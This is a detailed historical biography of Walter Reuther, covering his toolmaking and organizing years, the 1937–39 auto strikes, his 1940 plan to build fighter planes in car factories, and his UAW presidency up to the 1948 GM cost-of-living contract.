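# Walter Reuther: from Detroit tool-and-die maker to president of the United Auto Workers

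## Toolmaker and union organizer, 1907–1941

Walter Reuther (1907–1970) was an American labor leader who began as a skilled toolmaker, helped build the United Auto Workers (UAW) in the 1930s, and led it from 1946 until he died in a plane crash. According to Barkey's *Walter Phillips Reuther*, admirers and detractors agree that he was arguably the most influential American labor leader of the years after World War II. His early career depended on a skill that car companies could not do without, and on his decision to use it to help workers who lacked it.

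### Tool and die work, and two kinds of union

A tool and die maker is a machinist who makes the equipment used with production machines. A die is a shaped block of hardened steel that a press drives against sheet metal to stamp out a fender or a roof panel. A jig guides a cutting tool to the same spot on every piece, and a fixture holds the piece still. Toolmakers work from blueprints, to fine tolerances, often on one item at a time. The trade takes years to learn, while assembly-line workers of the 1930s could often learn their job in days.

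Car companies changed models every year, and each new body shape required new dies. Until toolmakers finished them, nobody could stamp or assemble the new car, so toolmakers had the most bargaining power during the changeover. In 1934 TIME reported that more than 3,000 members of a toolmakers' union, the Mechanics Educational Society, had walked out of 100 small Detroit shops. The union's strike the previous autumn had crippled the whole industry, but this one had much less effect because the season's peak had passed.

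The Mechanics Educational Society had grown up around a trade, as had most unions in the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the older of the two national federations. A craft union takes in people who practice one skill, wherever they work. In a car plant, toolmakers would belong to one union and electricians to another, while most workers would belong to none because they had no craft. An industrial union takes in everyone in the industry, skilled or not. John L. Lewis, the mine workers' president, broke with the AFL over this issue in 1935 and set up what became the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO). The UAW, founded within the AFL that same year, soon joined him.

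Congress also passed the National Labor Relations Act in 1935, usually called the Wagner Act after its sponsor. It barred employers from coercing workers who were organizing, firing or punishing them for union membership, or running a "company union" that the employer controlled. Employers also had to bargain with whatever representative a majority of the workers chose. A new National Labor Relations Board could hold elections to determine the majority's choice and order companies to stop breaking the law.

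For almost two years, it was unclear whether the act would survive. Most large companies, including General Motors (GM), expected the Supreme Court to strike it down, according to the encyclopedia article *General Motors Recognizes United Auto Workers*. The transcript in Lone Dissent's *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp* shows the Board defending the act before the Court on February 10, 1937, in a case about a steel company that had fired union members. The Court upheld the act that April. The major car strikes of the winter of 1936–37 therefore took place while workers had a legal right to organize but no dependable way to enforce it.

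### Wheeling, Ford and Gorky

Reuther came from Wheeling, West Virginia, where his father, a German immigrant, was president of the brewery workers' union and a leader of the local Socialist Party. He left school in his mid-teens and became an apprentice tool and die maker at Wheeling Steel. He lost a job in Wheeling for trying to organize a union, according to an AFL-CIO biography in VCU Libraries' *Reuther, Walter*. In 1927 he moved to Detroit, where Ford was advertising high wages and a shorter work week.

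At nineteen Reuther talked his way into a toolmaker's job at Ford that was supposed to require 25 years' experience. By 1931, according to the King Institute's *Reuther, Walter Philip*, he was a foreman over 40 other tool and die workers. In his free time he finished high school and took classes at Detroit City College, where he and his younger brothers Victor and Roy helped run a socialist student club. In 1932 he campaigned for Norman Thomas, the Socialist candidate for president.

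Reuther's employment at Ford ended that year, but whether he was fired or quit is disputed. He maintained that the company fired him for his socialist activity. According to Ford's employment record, he quit. Barkey and several other short biographies repeat Reuther's account but add no evidence for it. The question remains open because being fired made a better story for Reuther, and Ford had no reason to record that it had fired him for his politics.

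In 1933 he and Victor left for Europe, and from November of that year until June 1935 they worked in the toolroom of a Soviet car plant at Gorky that Ford had helped build. The Soviets needed people who knew the American machinery and could train others on it. Reuther complained about the plant's inefficiency in letters to the English-language *Moscow Daily News*. After returning to the United States, he still spoke warmly of the Soviet experiment at meetings of the Socialist Party and of the Friends of the Soviet Union, a Communist-sponsored group, in speeches that opponents cited for the rest of his life.

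### Was he a Communist?

Reuther worked closely with Communists in Detroit after he came home in 1935, a decade before he fought the Communist-backed faction for control of the UAW. Historians disagree over whether he joined the Communist Party.

The evidence that Reuther joined the Communist Party comes mostly from party members. In 1973 the historian Martin Glaberman published typed notes by Nat Ganley, a Communist who had been a UAW official, on the draft of a book about another Communist organizer. Ganley wrote that Reuther had been a "member-at-large" and that he had collected Reuther's dues himself. He advised cutting the passage because the party could not prove it and Reuther might sue. The notes are credible because Ganley had little reason to invent a claim he wanted left out. William Weinstone, the party's organizer in Detroit, also recalled asking Reuther to join in the fall of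 1935 and said that Reuther agreed.

Reuther always denied having been a Communist. In 1938 he wired a House committee, "I am not and never have been a member of the Communist Party." The telegram is weak evidence, because a union officer under attack as a red would have sent it whether or not it was true. His friendships are stronger evidence. In *Reuther the Red?*, his biographer Lichtenstein (2003) points to his long-standing ties with Detroit socialists who detested Stalin, and concludes that he worked with the Communists without joining. Lichtenstein grants, however, that there is much evidence that he did join, and that few historians would be surprised to learn that he had paid dues to two parties for a time. It is plausible but unproven that Reuther was briefly a member sometime between late 1935 and early 1937.

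*Reassessing The Historical UAW* (Devinatz, 2002) argued that Reuther was still a Communist Party member in February 1939, based on an anonymous account of a Communist meeting in Detroit that month, which lists him among the party members present. Lichtenstein had come across the same document and distrusted it. Its author was probably spying for a rival faction that saw Communists everywhere, and also listed Richard Frankensteen, another UAW vice president, whom no one else ever took for a party member. Reuther's conduct also fits poorly with membership. In the fall of 1938 he removed the leading Communists from the staff and election slate of his own local, and around the time of the meeting he hired a well-known anti-Communist as his publicist. Lichtenstein thinks Reuther may well have attended the meeting because all the factions were then trying to agree on a new UAW president.

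### Local 174 and the Kelsey-Hayes strike

Reuther entered the UAW by joining a local, or branch, at a GM parts plant where he did not work. He went as its delegate to the union's 1936 convention in South Bend, Indiana. Conservative delegates challenged his credentials every day, which, according to the AFL-CIO biography, kept his name constantly before the delegates. The convention elected him to the national executive board.

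Back in Detroit, Reuther persuaded several weak west-side locals to merge. They became Local 174 in September 1936, with 78 members and Reuther as president. *Early Days of the Union* (2016), by retired UAW member Jim Ward, describes how the local chose its first target. Ford's Rouge complex was far too big. Kelsey-Hayes had about 5,000 workers and a core of committed unionists, and it made wheels and brake drums mostly for Ford, which could not build cars without them.

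The organizers concentrated on the department that made hubs and brake drums. Men started there at 37.5 cents an hour, and women got 22.5 cents for the same job. Foremen kept speeding up the line. Victor Reuther and two other organizers took jobs in the department. A woman on the line had fainted from the pace earlier that year, and she agreed to fake another faint. On December 10, 1936, twenty minutes before the end of the first shift, she fell to the floor, and Victor pulled the main power switch and called a strike.

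The personnel manager wanted the men back at work, and Victor told him that only his brother Walter could arrange it, so the company brought Walter into the plant. According to MotorCities' *Two Halls, One Union*, Victor was on a crate making a union speech when Walter arrived and took over the speech. When the manager tugged at his trouser leg and objected, Walter replied that he could not tell the workers to do anything until he had organized them. Hundreds signed up that day.

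Management agreed to talk, then stalled and tried to revive its company union. On the day the company union was to meet, several thousand UAW supporters marched to the hall, took over the meeting and voted to abolish it. After a few more short stoppages, the company barred the union's negotiators and threatened to fire anyone who stayed on the premises after quitting time. On December 14 several hundred people stayed. Estimates range from 300 (MotorCities) to about 500 in two plants (Ward).

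This was a sit-down strike, in which workers stop work and remain inside so that the company cannot run the plant with replacements. Rubber workers in Akron, Ohio, had used the tactic first, according to MotorCities, followed by a UAW local in South Bend and then by workers at Midland Steel in Detroit, a month before Kelsey-Hayes. City and county officials would not evict the strikers, because they had entered lawfully as employees. Pickets outside kept the company from moving its machinery to another site. When a dozen professional strikebreakers slipped in on the fourth night, union lookouts trapped them in the infirmary while the local's secretary telephoned every union meeting in town for help. Within hours a few thousand people stood outside shouting for the strikebreakers to be thrown out, and the strikebreakers left under police escort.

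Meanwhile Ford, the most anti-union company in the industry, was running out of parts. Harry Bennett, who ran its private security force, pushed Kelsey-Hayes to deal with the UAW by warning that Ford would buy elsewhere if it did not settle. The two sides settled just before Christmas, after about ten days. Men and women alike would earn 75 cents an hour, double the men's starting rate and more than triple the women's. The settlement also slowed the line by 20 percent and provided for union shop stewards, an elected shop committee, and layoffs by seniority. Much of the detail in these accounts comes from Victor Reuther's memoir of four decades later, so the dialogue may be embellished, but the outline is sound. *Strike Settled in Detroit* (1936), a cable of December 24 in New Zealand's The Press, reported a higher minimum wage at the plant and an expected end to Ford's shortage of brake drums.

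Sources give different figures for the local's growth, mostly because the figures are from different dates. The local had 78 members when it began in September and perhaps 200 on the eve of the strike. It grew to about 3,000 within days of the strike, some 30,000 workers in 76 shops by mid-1937, and 35,000 by that Christmas. The larger figures probably include many workers the union represented who did not reliably pay dues.

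Hours after the settlement Victor left for Flint, GM's main manufacturing town, where workers began a 44-day sit-down strike on December 30. The strike made the UAW a national force. Roy was already in Flint, organizing and planning, and Victor spoke to the strikers from a car fitted with loudspeakers when police attacked with tear gas and bullets. Walter worked mainly in Detroit, where he led a supporting strike at the Fleetwood plant, which made Cadillac bodies. Popular accounts tend to credit the Flint strike to "the Reuthers" in general. The AFL-CIO biography gives Walter a key role in planning it, which seems to overstate his part. The copy of the February 1937 agreement at Virginia Tech has three union signatures, from Lewis, a CIO lawyer and the UAW's vice president Wyndham Mortimer. GM recognized the union only as the bargaining agent for its own members, a limit that mattered two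 years later.

### The beating at the Rouge

Chrysler signed with the union in the spring of 1937, which left Ford still to be organized. Ford's Rouge plant had 90,000 workers, and Bennett's Service Department watched them so closely that they learned to talk out of the side of their mouths, according to Looking Back, Moving Forward's *Ford Takes on the Union* (2019).

Reuther planned a mass distribution of leaflets at the gates during the afternoon shift change on May 26, and had a permit for it. He and his colleagues expected trouble, so they invited clergymen, reporters and staff from a Senate committee on civil liberties to watch. Women from the union's auxiliary came to hand out the leaflets, in the mistaken belief that Bennett's men would not hit them.

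Reuther, Frankensteen and two others climbed to a pedestrian overpass at one of the gates and posed for newspaper photographers. *Battle of the Overpass*, an online exhibit by the Henry Ford museum, says the men waiting for them included a gang boss, two wrestlers and a boxer. Ford's men pulled Frankensteen's coat down over his arms and kicked him in the head, kidneys and groin. They repeatedly lifted Reuther and threw him down, kicked him, and drove him down the stairs. Elsewhere around the plant, they shoved and punched the women back onto their streetcars and seized cameras. One photographer saved his pictures, and newspapers across the country printed them the next day.

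The pictures showed Ford's methods to people who had only heard about them, and most accounts hold that opinion turned against the company, though how far is hard to measure. Ford pulled its advertising from *Time*, *Life* and *Fortune* in response to the coverage. It also faced legal action under the Wagner Act, which the Supreme Court had by then upheld. In July TIME reported that the Labor Board had accused Ford of virtually every unfair practice the law covered. But Ford fought the Board for years, and the Board's order to stop was still before the Sixth Circuit appeals court in *National Labor Relations Board v. Ford Motor Co* (1940). The beating made Reuther nationally known but did not get the union into the Rouge.

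### The 1939 toolmakers' strike

By early 1939 the UAW was close to losing what it had won at GM. A recession had put many members out of work. The union's president, Homer Martin, had fallen out with most of his board and led a breakaway UAW back to the AFL, so two unions with the same name claimed the same workers. When Reuther took charge of the CIO union's GM department that spring, only about 6 percent of GM's production workers were paying dues. GM said it could not tell which UAW to deal with and stopped recognizing either as the workers' representative.

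An ordinary strike might have shown how few people would follow the union out, so Reuther called out the toolmakers, who were loyal to the CIO union and whose work no one else could do. The timing also helped, because July was when GM's toolrooms completed the jigs and dies for the coming year's cars, as TIME's *Labor* explained that summer. GM had about 8,000 tool and die makers and 100,000 production workers, and the production workers could do nothing on the 1940 models until the toolmakers had finished. After that, the company would lay the toolmakers off for the season, and the union would lose its leverage until the next year.

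On July 5 Reuther called 800 toolmakers out on strike at one Fisher Body plant in Detroit. He called out 2,900 more at four plants the next day, and 2,300 at another four the day after. TIME compared the method to cutting off one finger at a time to cripple a hand. The staggered walkouts kept the strike in the newspapers and left GM unsure which plant would be next, while the toolmakers not yet called out kept earning wages. More than 90 percent had voted for the strike in all but one of the nine plants.

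Reuther asked for at least 10 cents more an hour, double pay on Sundays and a union label on every tool and die. GM immediately recognized that stamping a CIO label on its dies would concede that the CIO's UAW was the real one. The company proposed that the workers vote on that question before any bargaining. The request seemed reasonable, but the union refused because an election would have used up the weeks in which the toolmakers had any power. Martin called the strike an outlaw affair that pitted a few hundred skilled men against 100,000 production workers. GM played on the same division by announcing that anyone laid off because of the strike would be denied the loans it usually made to idle workers.

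The production workers did not turn on the strikers, and the delay began to hurt GM's position in the market. GM had started July a week ahead of Chrysler in preparing its new models, but four weeks later, with 7,500 toolmakers out at twelve plants, it was a week behind, according to TIME's *National Affairs*. In Cleveland, 3,000 pickets fought 450 police officers outside a Fisher Body plant, and 35 people went to the hospital.

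GM settled in early August. It agreed to a higher wage scale for its skilled workers and accepted the CIO union as sole bargaining agent in the 41 plants where only that union had shop committees. The National Film Preservation Foundation's *United Action Means Victory*, which describes the UAW's film about the strike, notes that the union claimed victory on the ground that a general wage agreement amounted to recognition. That was a fair claim, but the larger gains came the next year. In April 1940 GM's workers finally had their election, and the CIO union took 68 percent of about 134,000 votes. A national contract followed in June.

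In April 1941 a ten-day strike shut the Rouge, and Ford became the last major car manufacturer to recognize the UAW, according to The Henry Ford's *Labor Unrest at the Ford Rouge Plant*. Reuther's union post was still at GM, and since the previous December he had also been promoting his plan to build 500 fighter planes a day in car factories. Ford then gave the union more than GM had, including a union shop, under which every worker had to join. Henry Ford is supposed to have told Reuther that this put the UAW on his side, and that they could now fight General Motors and Wall Street together.

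## The 1940 plan to build 500 planes a day in car factories

In the fall of 1940 Britain badly needed aircraft, and American factories could not build them fast enough. President Roosevelt had called in May for 50,000 planes a year. That summer the aircraft industry could build at most about 15,000, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The government responded mainly by building new factories, but a new assembly plant took an average of 18 months to turn out its first acceptable plane and 31 months to reach full operation.

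Car companies, meanwhile, had machines and buildings that stood idle for part of every year. Reuther, who had won the toolmakers' strike of 1939 by taking advantage of the model-year schedule, now proposed using this idle capacity to build fighter planes.

### How the plan was to work

Reuther drew up the plan with designing engineers and toolmakers from the car plants. In *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* (1940), he promised 500 fighters a day after six months of preparation. The aircraft companies would keep building large bombers and specialized planes, and the car industry's fighters would add to their output.

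Reuther calculated that over a full year the industry used only about half its capacity. Nash could have built its whole year's output in 50 working days, and Dodge in 111. Some machines stood idle even at the height of the season. Chevrolet's engine plant in Flint had made 380 engines an hour in 1937 but was now making 282, with one of its four lines shut down. A newer plant in Tonawanda, New York, was making 65 an hour and could have made 90. Together the two plants were building 347 engines an hour and could have built 470.

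A production board would start by sending engineers to survey every car and parts plant and record which machines were idle and for how long. It would then break the design of a single fighter into parts and assign each part to the plant whose idle equipment suited it best. Reuther wanted the work spread widely so that each plant would have one or two new problems to solve instead of a hundred.

Toolmakers would then build the dies, jigs and fixtures needed to make aircraft parts on car machinery. Body plants would stamp pieces of wing and fuselage on their presses. Engine parts would go to the Hupmobile factory in Detroit, which had built 371 cars the year before and now stood empty. Reuther thought it had room to assemble 500 engines a day. Trucks would carry the large sections to cheap hangars at the Detroit and Cleveland airports, where crews would assemble the planes and pilots would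 fly them away. The first few thousand planes would have faults, and Reuther suggested using them as trainers.

The plan depended on toolmakers. Reuther counted 7,500 who were unemployed or doing ordinary production work. If the companies put off their next models for six months, he estimated, 12,000 to 15,000 skilled workers would be free to tool up for aircraft. Customers could still buy new cars, which would look like last year's. He also argued that if the companies spread car production evenly over twelve months, they could switch many of their machines to aircraft without building fewer cars.

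The board would have nine members, three each from government, management and labor, with full authority over aircraft production in the car and parts industries.

### From Murray's letter to the companies' refusal

Philip Murray, the new president of the CIO, sent the plan to Roosevelt with a letter dated December 20, 1940. Roosevelt asked William Knudsen to draft a reply. Knudsen, a former president of GM, oversaw industrial production on the National Defense Advisory Commission. In his draft of December 28, he suggested a meeting but also pointed out that bombers were the planes the country needed most.

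That evening Reuther presented the plan on NBC radio. In *More Airplanes for Defense* (Reuther, 1940), he told listeners that the new engine factories would not start producing until the fall of 1942, and that Hitler would not wait for them. If the government treated the car industry as one great production unit, he said, it could "swamp the Luftwaffe."

Some officials were enthusiastic. Jerome Frank, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote to Roosevelt on December 30 that he and seven others had questioned Reuther for several hours and that all of them were greatly impressed. They asked the president to give Reuther at least an hour. Frank also passed on a suggestion for public hearings, and warned that within a few weeks the companies would begin tooling for their new models. The next day Roosevelt forwarded the memo to Knudsen with a note asking Knudsen to talk to him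 about it, and wrote in a separate note to him that the program deserved a good deal of attention.

Knudsen gave Reuther a hearing and, according to Reuther, promised blueprints of a plane, which never came. The union could not develop the plan further without the car companies, which refused to cooperate. They called the plan technically unsound, but they also had commercial reasons to refuse. Car sales were the best since 1929, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* notes that no company would convert its own plants unless all its competitors did the same. The aircraft manufacturers did not want Detroit as a competitor. By the end of January 1941 the government had dropped the plan. That month it also decided not to cut car production during the first half of the year.

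### The technical objections

The UAW's research department listed 17 objections to the plan in January 1941, in papers filed with Reuther's broadcast. It answered only a few, though the plan had already addressed others.

The *New York Times* argued that car plants could not make aircraft engines. A typical car engine produced about 100 horsepower and its weight hardly mattered, while a combat engine had to produce well over 1,000 and be as light as possible. The paper expected the machines to need complete rebuilding. According to the plan, however, more precise tooling would produce more precise parts, and GM was already doing this. Cadillac's Detroit plant was using retooled car machinery to make some of the most difficult parts of the Allison aircraft engine.

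The war settled that question in Reuther's favor, since car companies built well over half of the country's aircraft engines. Building them in quantity was harder. *Business Week* estimated that a fighter's engine took about 4,000 man-hours of work, while the union's own figures put a complete 1940 car at 189. By those figures, one aircraft engine took as much labor as about 21 cars, so Chevrolet's spare capacity of 123 car engines an hour is a poor guide to how many aircraft engines it could have built.

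According to the plan, Chevrolet's forge shop in Detroit, working at full capacity, could make the forgings for 500 aircraft engines a day as well as those for a million cars a year. The *Times* replied that car-plant hammers struck a blow of 12,000 pounds, while aluminum forgings for aircraft engines required 40,000. The union's list does not address this objection, and it stands because the plan gave the number of hammers and presses without showing that they were powerful enough for the work.

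Officials quoted by the Associated Press said there would not be enough aluminum. The union noted that they had recently said the opposite. When the aircraft maker Northrop cut production and blamed a lack of aluminum, the Aluminum Company of America and the Defense Commission had rebuked it for ordering too late. The union argued that if the shortage was real, the government should restrict civilian uses first, and carmakers could substitute iron for some of their aluminum parts. This was a fair point, but substituting iron would not have freed much aluminum, because the car industry used less than 10 percent of the country's supply in 1939.

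The same officials doubted that anyone could get enough machine tools within six months. Reuther's best argument was that new aircraft plants would need lathes, grinders and presses too, and would have to order them from toolbuilders who already had more work than they could handle. Fisher Body's Cleveland plant was using huge presses, which cost $150,000 or more each, at less than half capacity. Adapting machines like these required only new dies and fixtures, plus a few special machines.

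Reuther and GM's president, Charles E. Wilson, were still disputing how much car-making machinery could be used for aircraft work when they debated in front of about 100 reporters in March 1942. In the transcript, *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), Wilson said that Cadillac's production lines could supply only a fifth of the machines needed for its Allison work, or 15 percent by value. Reuther replied that 85 percent of the machines in Ford's new aircraft engine plant were of the same kinds that car plants used. A trade-press editor objected that "lathe" and "grinder" were only generic names, and that a machine built for a car's crankshaft might not be able to handle an aircraft's. Reuther conceded the point for crankshaft lathes. Both figures could be correct, because Wilson was counting machines that GM could move to the new job, while Reuther was counting types of machine.

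Two other well-known percentages are just as hard to compare. Alfred Sloan, GM's chairman, is usually credited with the claim that only 10 to 15 percent of a car plant's equipment could be used for defense work. Reuther's defenders contrast this with a later figure credited to K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler, that 89 percent of his company's machine tools were used for war production. But the two men ran different companies, and "equipment" includes conveyors, furnaces and plating tanks as well as machine tools. War production also included trucks and tanks, which are much more like cars than aircraft are. And Keller was speaking after car production had stopped, when the machines were no longer needed for cars.

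The most damaging objection was that the plan required too many workers. *Business Week* estimated that a fighter took about 16,000 man-hours to build. (The first digit is smudged in the union's copy, but 16,000 is the figure that fits the rest of the magazine's calculation.) At that rate, 500 planes a day would take 8 million man-hours, or a million people working eight-hour shifts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimated Labor Requirements for the Aircraft Industry under National Defense Program* (1940) put the entire aircraft workforce that October at 205,600 and projected that the industry would need 455,500 workers by the following August. Reuther could point to at least 100,000 former car workers who were unemployed or on federal work relief. Idle presses could not make up the difference, because workers spent most of the hours on assembly, using small tools.

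The union might have replied that mass production would reduce the hours. By its count, the labor in a car had fallen from more than 1,000 man-hours in 1904 to 189 in 1940. Aircraft hours did fall in a similar way. According to *The Production Record*, a later chapter of the official history, the airframe of a P-47 fighter took 22,200 man-hours in January 1943 and 9,100 a year later. But *Business Week* had allowed only about 10,000 for the airframe. That was close to what an experienced wartime factory achieved, though with a heavier plane, and was probably too low for a factory just starting out. Reuther would have needed roughly a million workers in the first year, when he had the least time to find and train them.

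### One fighter or forty types

The plan could work only if each plant kept making the same part for a long time, which meant settling on one design. Wilson argued in the debate that the armed forces needed 35 to 40 types, from dive bombers to troop carriers, and had to keep changing them in response to combat. The plan did not specify its fighter's power, its armament, or whether its engine would be cooled by air or liquid. Roosevelt's 1943 target for planes of all types was lower than the number of fighters Reuther had proposed to build.

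Reuther answered that the services were already reducing the number of plane types, and that Germany had reached its production numbers by standardizing. Wilson then cited a magazine article listing 56 types that Germany used. Reuther had a stronger argument about tanks. He said car companies were putting several different engines into the same model of tank because each wanted to use its own, and that armies in the field would have to stock parts for all of them.

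*The Army Air Forces in World War II* calls the choice of a fighter the plan's chief weakness. By the fall of 1940 bomber production was the bottleneck, and the country already had enough capacity for fighters or could easily add it. Reuther said his plan could also produce bombers, in smaller numbers, but few people noticed because the figure of 500 a day got all the attention. The history adds that freezing the designs of 1940 on the scale he proposed might have been disastrous.

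That judgment comes from the service whose choices Reuther was questioning, but later events support it. The Air Corps had also hoped to build its program around a few proven designs, and found that it could not. It had factories mass-produce basic models, then sent the finished planes to separate modification centers, where workers added guns, armor or fuel tanks for a particular theater of war. These centers employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. A standard design was therefore workable only with a second workforce, which Reuther's plan had not allowed for.

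### The union's seats on the board

Car executives were alarmed by the proposal to give labor a third of the seats on a board that would run production. Wilson said he objected because nobody would be in charge. He said nine people from three camps would become "a debating society" that would decide slowly and readily find excuses for failure. He wanted to leave production to the men with long experience of it. He also called the plan political and complained that Reuther had never submitted it to GM.

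Reuther replied that GM had no power over Ford or Chrysler, so only the government could coordinate the industry. For example, he said, Fisher Body had the largest tool and die shop in the world, yet some shops had more work than they could handle while others stood idle, because each company placed its own jobs. He denied wanting a shop steward beside every foreman. He said labor would help set policy at the top and managers would continue to run their plants.

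Wilson's worry about slow decisions was reasonable, but it applied to any board that made competing companies share machines, with or without union members. Giving the union seats on the board would also have challenged management's exclusive right to decide what a plant would make and how. Reuther challenged that right again in 1945, when he demanded a say over GM's prices. It is hard to tell how much this challenge influenced the companies' refusal, because they had enough technical and commercial reasons to refuse anyway. They had also already begun their own survey without labor. In the fall of 1940, at the government's request, they had set up an Automotive Committee for Air Defense to find out what their plants could contribute to the bomber program.

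### What wartime production showed

At 300 working days a year, 500 planes a day comes to 150,000 a year. American production of military planes peaked in 1944 at about 96,000. Those planes were more complex than a 1940 fighter and, at an average of over 11,000 pounds, far heavier, so Reuther's plan would have needed less metal and labor than the raw numbers suggest. Even so, he was promising that in the summer of 1941 the car industry could use its idle time to build planes at a rate about 50 percent higher than the whole country reached in 1944.

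The six-month schedule was also unrealistic. Converting a car engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took about 23 months, roughly as long as building a new engine plant, because toolbuilders needed that long to make the special machinery. Reuther had assumed that the plants would need very few such machines.

He was right, though, about the danger of relying on new factories. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-plane factories authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane. He was also closer than the companies on how much machinery they could convert. The companies had estimated 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools, while union leaders and the machine-tool industry had estimated 50 percent. By June 1942, about 66 percent were doing war work. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that the companies, even if sincere, had tended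 to understate what was possible.

That conversion was not a full test of the plan, because the government had halted production of passenger cars and light trucks at the end of January 1942. The companies could then use all their machines, toolmakers and floor space for war production, as well as the steel and rubber that had gone into cars. Reuther had proposed using only what was left over while they kept building about four million cars a year. According to the official history, it is doubtful that anyone could have run so large a program without cutting car production. In the debate, Reuther told Wilson that he had not called for a complete halt in 1940, but that by February 1941 he was telling officials shortages would force a cut.

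Ford struggled to mass-produce planes even when it had no cars to build. Its new factory at Willow Run, outside Detroit, used assembly-line methods to build B-24 bombers, and fell so far behind that in September 1943 Army officials suggested a government takeover. In August 1944 it produced 428 bombers. Ford had taken about two years to learn the work in one plant. Reuther wanted to build fighters, which would have been easier, but dozens of plants with different owners would have had to learn the work together.

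A smaller version of the plan would have been easier to carry out. The government could have surveyed the idle plants and had companies share toolrooms and skip their 1942 models, without promising 500 planes a day. Wilson said that skipping the models would have left toolmakers idle in the spring of 1941, because the government had not yet placed enough defense orders to keep them busy. But some of the waste Reuther described was real. In January 1941 General Echols, one of the Air Corps officers in charge of aircraft production, complained that GM, Ford and Chrysler were insisting on new buildings and tools while the plants of weaker companies such as Willys-Overland and Graham-Paige stood idle.

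## Strikes, contracts and automation under Reuther's union presidency, 1945–1970

After Pearl Harbor, the leaders of the UAW, including Reuther, pledged not to strike for the rest of the war. The government held down wage rates, and overtime made up some of the difference. Many workers still walked out in short, unauthorized strikes. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the overtime began to disappear. Reuther, who still ran the union's GM department, had a wage demand ready within days.

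### The General Motors strike of 1945–46

Reuther asked GM to raise hourly pay by 30 percent without raising the price of its cars. The raise was meant to make up for the shorter work week. Many war workers had put in 48 hours a week, with time and a half for the last eight, so they earned 52 hours' pay. To earn as much in 40 hours, they needed 30 percent more an hour.

The demand about prices was much more unusual. Reuther argued that GM could cover the raise from its wartime profits and from the efficiency of full production. If companies added raises to their prices, he said, workers would be no better off and could not afford to buy what the factories made. He offered to accept less if GM opened its books and proved it could not pay. GM refused, calling his demands un-American and socialist, and about 320,000 workers struck on November 21. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018) attributes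 the strikes of that period mainly to prices rising faster than wages during the war, and much less to radicalism. That is probably true of most of the GM strikers, who had more at stake in the raise than in Reuther's theory of prices.

GM fought the price demand harder than the raise. It could estimate the cost of a raise and recover it from customers once the government relaxed price controls. A promise on prices would have given the union a say in what cars should cost, and the union could later have asked for a say in profits or investment. When a fact-finding board appointed by President Truman decided to consider GM's ability to pay, the company walked out of the hearings. In January the board recommended a raise of 19.5 cents an hour, which it thought GM could afford without charging more for its cars. Reuther accepted the recommendation, but GM rejected it.

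Other settlements then undercut him. Ford and Chrysler settled with the UAW for 18 and 18.5 cents. The steelworkers accepted 18.5 cents, as did the United Electrical Workers, a Communist-led union representing 30,000 GM employees. Reuther held out for one more cent until March 13, 1946, the 113th day of the strike. He then settled for 18.5 cents and some smaller gains, including GM's agreement to deduct union dues from paychecks. GM made no promises about prices and did not open its books.

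GM's workers had been averaging about $1.12 an hour. Reuther had demanded a 30 percent raise, or about 34 cents an hour, and they got 16.5 percent, a little over half of that. (Accounts that give the raise as 17.5 percent imply a lower average wage, about $1.06.) A worker who missed 16 weeks at 40 hours lost about $720 in pay and, at an extra $7.40 a week, needed almost two years to earn it back. But prices rose nearly 20 percent in the twelve months after the settlement, as price controls collapsed, and left him worse off than before the strike.

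Reuther tried the price argument again in August 1957, when he proposed that the three big carmakers cut the price of their 1958 models by at least $100. In return, the union would take their lower earnings into account in its wage demands. TIME reported that all three refused. GM's president called the proposal a publicity maneuver, and Chrysler's president said Reuther was asking management to "abdicate its responsibilities."

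### Winning the union

Two weeks after the GM settlement, Reuther ran for president of the UAW against R. J. Thomas, who had held the office since 1939. Thomas's main ally was George Addes, the secretary-treasurer, whose faction included the union's Communists and many non-Communists. Reuther's supporters included Catholic anti-Communists, socialists and some Trotskyists. Thomas had criticized the GM strike as badly timed. Reuther blamed its poor result partly on the electrical workers' separate deal, and blaming the deal helped him make an issue of Communist influence.

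The UAW's own history quotes an admirer who said Reuther was the only person he knew who could "reminisce about the future." Reuther won the presidency by 124 votes out of nearly 8,800, but his allies did less well. The convention reelected Addes, made Thomas a vice president, and left their faction in control of the executive board.

For the next year and a half Reuther was president without a majority on the union's board. In 1947 the Thomas–Addes faction proposed a merger with the Farm Equipment Workers, a smaller union with Communist leaders. The merger would have given the faction hundreds more votes at the next convention. Reuther campaigned against it, and the members voted it down. That June Congress passed the Taft–Hartley Act, which denied a union the services of the Labor Board unless its officers swore that they were not Communists. Reuther was willing to comply, but Addes wanted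 to resist. In November the convention reelected Reuther almost without opposition, voted Addes and Thomas out of office, and gave Reuther's side 18 of the 22 board seats.

Reuther then replaced many of his opponents on the union's staff. His admirers credit him with ending Communist influence in the UAW. He also ended serious competition for its top offices, and the caucus he led held the presidency until 2023.

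On April 20, 1948, someone fired a shotgun through Reuther's kitchen window and shattered his right arm. Police never solved the case.

### The cost-of-living formula and the annual raise

Reuther was still recovering when the union signed a new contract with GM in May 1948. Its main ideas came from the company. El-Messidi (1976), in *Sure Principles Midst Uncertainties*, credits them to GM's president, Charles E. Wilson, who had debated Reuther over aircraft production in 1942. El-Messidi was the daughter of GM's news director and relied partly on interviews that GM helped arrange, so her account may favor the company. However, EBSCO's *General Motors and the UAW Introduce the COLA Clause* also describes the plan as Wilson's and as presented to the union by GM. Wilson wanted fewer strikes and more predictable costs.

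The workers got 11 cents an hour at once and another 3 cents a year later. Every three months, GM would also adjust their pay to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, adding one cent an hour for every 1.14 points the index rose.

Preis (1948), a journalist in the Trotskyist press, calculated the first cost-of-living adjustment. Between April and July 1948 the index rose from 169.3 to 173.7, or 4.4 points. Dividing by 1.14 gives 3.86, and since the formula counted only whole cents, the raise was 3 cents. GM announced the raise for 333,000 employees as soon as the new index came out, as the Press reported in *America's Cost of Living* (1948). EBSCO gives the trigger as 1.14 percent instead of 1.14 points, but that must be an error, because the index had risen only 2.6 percent, which would have produced a raise of 2 cents.

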